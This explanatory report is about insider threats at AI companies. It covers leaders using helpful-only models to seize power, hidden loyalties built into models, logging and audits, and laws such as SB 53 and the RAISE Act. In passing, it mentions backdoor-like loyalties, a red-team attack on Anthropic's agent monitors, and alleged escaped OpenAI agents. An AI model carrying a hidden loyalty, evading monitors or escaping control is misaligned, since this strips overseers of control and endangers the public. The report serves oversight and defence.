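They describe three ways it could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into models that other people then deploy. A few senior people could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

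The third route is mainly a problem of staff access. Suppose a chief executive can run an unreleased, helpful-only model without its use being logged. If one eight-GPU machine can run 100 agents at once, 1% of a 10,000-GPU cluster could run 1,250. The executive could use them to discredit a regulator or break into a competitor's systems. Unless their training led them to refuse, none of the agents would resign in protest or speak to a journalist. Charnock and colleagues also list concentrated power within AI companies as a concern about internal models.

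Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set rules on misuse and enforce them against everyone, including senior staff. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, advanced systems shared among several parties so that no small group has exclusive use, and stronger government oversight. In an access system, this means leaders use ordinary accounts under their own names, with the same logging as other staff. A chief executive rarely needs access to model weights or a helpful-only model. Any override should immediately alert a board member and an outside auditor whom the executive can't dismiss alone.

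One objection is that the danger is remote. A coup still requires control of soldiers and buildings, and no one person has yet gained that control through an AI model. Critics can also argue that the measures would only move power elsewhere. If a government gained access to the strongest models to oversee the company, its leaders could misuse them, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues take seriously. Sharing models with more parties would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

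Leaders may object for the ordinary reason that they don't want the security team to read their questions to an internal model about legal advice, a merger or an employee's illness. The company can encrypt this text so that reading it requires approval from both a board member and an outside auditor, and show the security team only the time, the model and the amount of computing power used. The team could then spot a job with 1,250 agents without learning about an executive's legal problem.

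Logging leaders' use seems worthwhile even to someone who thinks a coup is very unlikely, because it costs little and would also deter leaders from reading an employee's complaint or a critic's chats. Logging is weakest in a company whose founder can replace everyone who receives the alerts. In such a company, only an outsider with a legal right to the records can provide a real check. SB 53 deals with a small part of this problem. Large developers must tell officers and directors each quarter about reports from the anonymous channel, but they need not tell an officer or director about a report that accuses that person.

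### What outsiders can ask for

A regulator, auditor or large customer can ask a company for evidence that its controls work, but can't watch its staff. To assess an insider's means, Delaney and colleagues ask how much an internal model would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, compared with public models, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. To assess motive, they ask for a summary of background checks for high-risk jobs, the number of people the company has flagged, and what it did about them.

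Most of their requests concern opportunity. The table shows how a fictional company with 5,000 employees might answer some of them, and what an outsider should ask next.

| Request | Fictional answer | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| People who can query unreleased models | 3,100 staff and 400 contractors | How many did so last month? |
| People who can fine-tune them | 260 | Who approves the training data? |
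| People who can reach weights, including those of retired models | 20 now; 200 can request access | How many requests did approvers refuse? |
| People with models that have reduced filters | 45 | Does this include contractors and test accounts? |
| Logging of model use | 99.2% of sessions | What happens in the other 0.8%? |
| Tests by people playing malicious insiders | Staff detected 4 of 6 attempts | Has the company fixed the gaps behind the other two? |
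| Security breaches | 3 | How did the company find them, and what did it change? |

The follow-up questions matter because a company can report only what it knows. Before Anthropic discovered its filter failure, it might honestly have reported that only a small number of people had reduced filters, leaving out some 50,000 contractors. Counting accounts directly from the servers would have been more likely to find them than asking each team. The missing 0.8% of sessions could likewise be due to a harmless software fault, or they could be the only sessions that anyone needed to hide.

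Six tests are also too few to measure how well a company detects insiders, since catching four out of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The tests are still useful, because each failure shows a particular gap. Delaney and colleagues want some of them to imitate an insider backed by a state intelligence service, who would have far more resources than a dishonest employee acting alone. They also ask whether the company trains staff to recognise manipulation and coercion, and whether staff can confidentially report a suspected approach by a foreign agent.

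An outsider learns more by testing a control than by reading about it. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. His work concerned agents, but an auditor could test staff controls in a similar way, by using an ordinary engineer's account to try to open a folder that the account shouldn't have access to.

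Delaney and colleagues also propose that companies include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why any of the suggested evidence is missing. They recommend a report every three months, or a full update within 14 days if a new model or an incident seriously undermines the previous case for safety. Readers can use the counterarguments to judge a report's quality quickly, because a company that can't think of any way its staff might evade the controls probably hasn't tried hard to find one.

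### What the laws require

Current laws require much less detail than this. SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Delaney and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text on these points, and neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore comply with a plan that barely mentions staff access.

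The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats and to describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Developers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audits don't start until 2028. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Six companies agreed to do so under a voluntary accord, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline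 for external auditor*.

| Measure | Main duty relevant to staff access | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Plan for risks from internal use; regular summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Substantially the same plan and summaries | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
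| EU code of practice | Protection against insiders; description of security measures | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies to signatories |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Not compared here | 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and internal safety teams | None among the December deadlines | 31 December 2026 |

Under the White House deadlines, companies will hire their auditors before they know the standards, so contracts should allow the auditor to add tests in February. Contracts should also let the auditor report directly to the board and choose which log entries to inspect. An auditor who sees only documents that management selected can confirm that a policy exists, but not that anyone follows it.

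Regulators can struggle to get evidence even with legal powers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its escaped agents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This is one side's account, and the case is about AI agents, not staff. If the account is accurate, regulators who want to inspect access records will need a clear right to the originals. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is yet law.

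### Publishing evidence without helping a thief

An employee who knows that an alert sounds at one terabyte can copy 900 gigabytes without triggering it. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend sending information on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex. Companies similarly seldom publish the results of tests in which hired hackers attack their systems. Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the published version.

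Companies should publish some of this information instead of putting it all in the annex. A rough headcount is little use to a thief who already works at the company, and a foreign agency can find many of the relevant engineers through their papers and online profiles. But the public can learn a lot if it sees that the number of people with access to weights has risen from 20 to 400. Companies could publish approximate headcounts, the share of use they log, the date of the last outside test and the number of confirmed breaches. They could keep alert limits, sampling methods and unrepaired weaknesses confidential, and publish each weakness after fixing it.

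A company that looks carefully for misuse may appear worse than one that hardly looks. Suppose one company reviews 60,000 accesses and reports 12 breaches, while another reviews 200 and reports none. The first has found misuse in 0.02% of the accesses it checked. The second company's result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%, 75 times as high. Companies should therefore publish how many accesses they reviewed and how they chose them, alongside the number of breaches.
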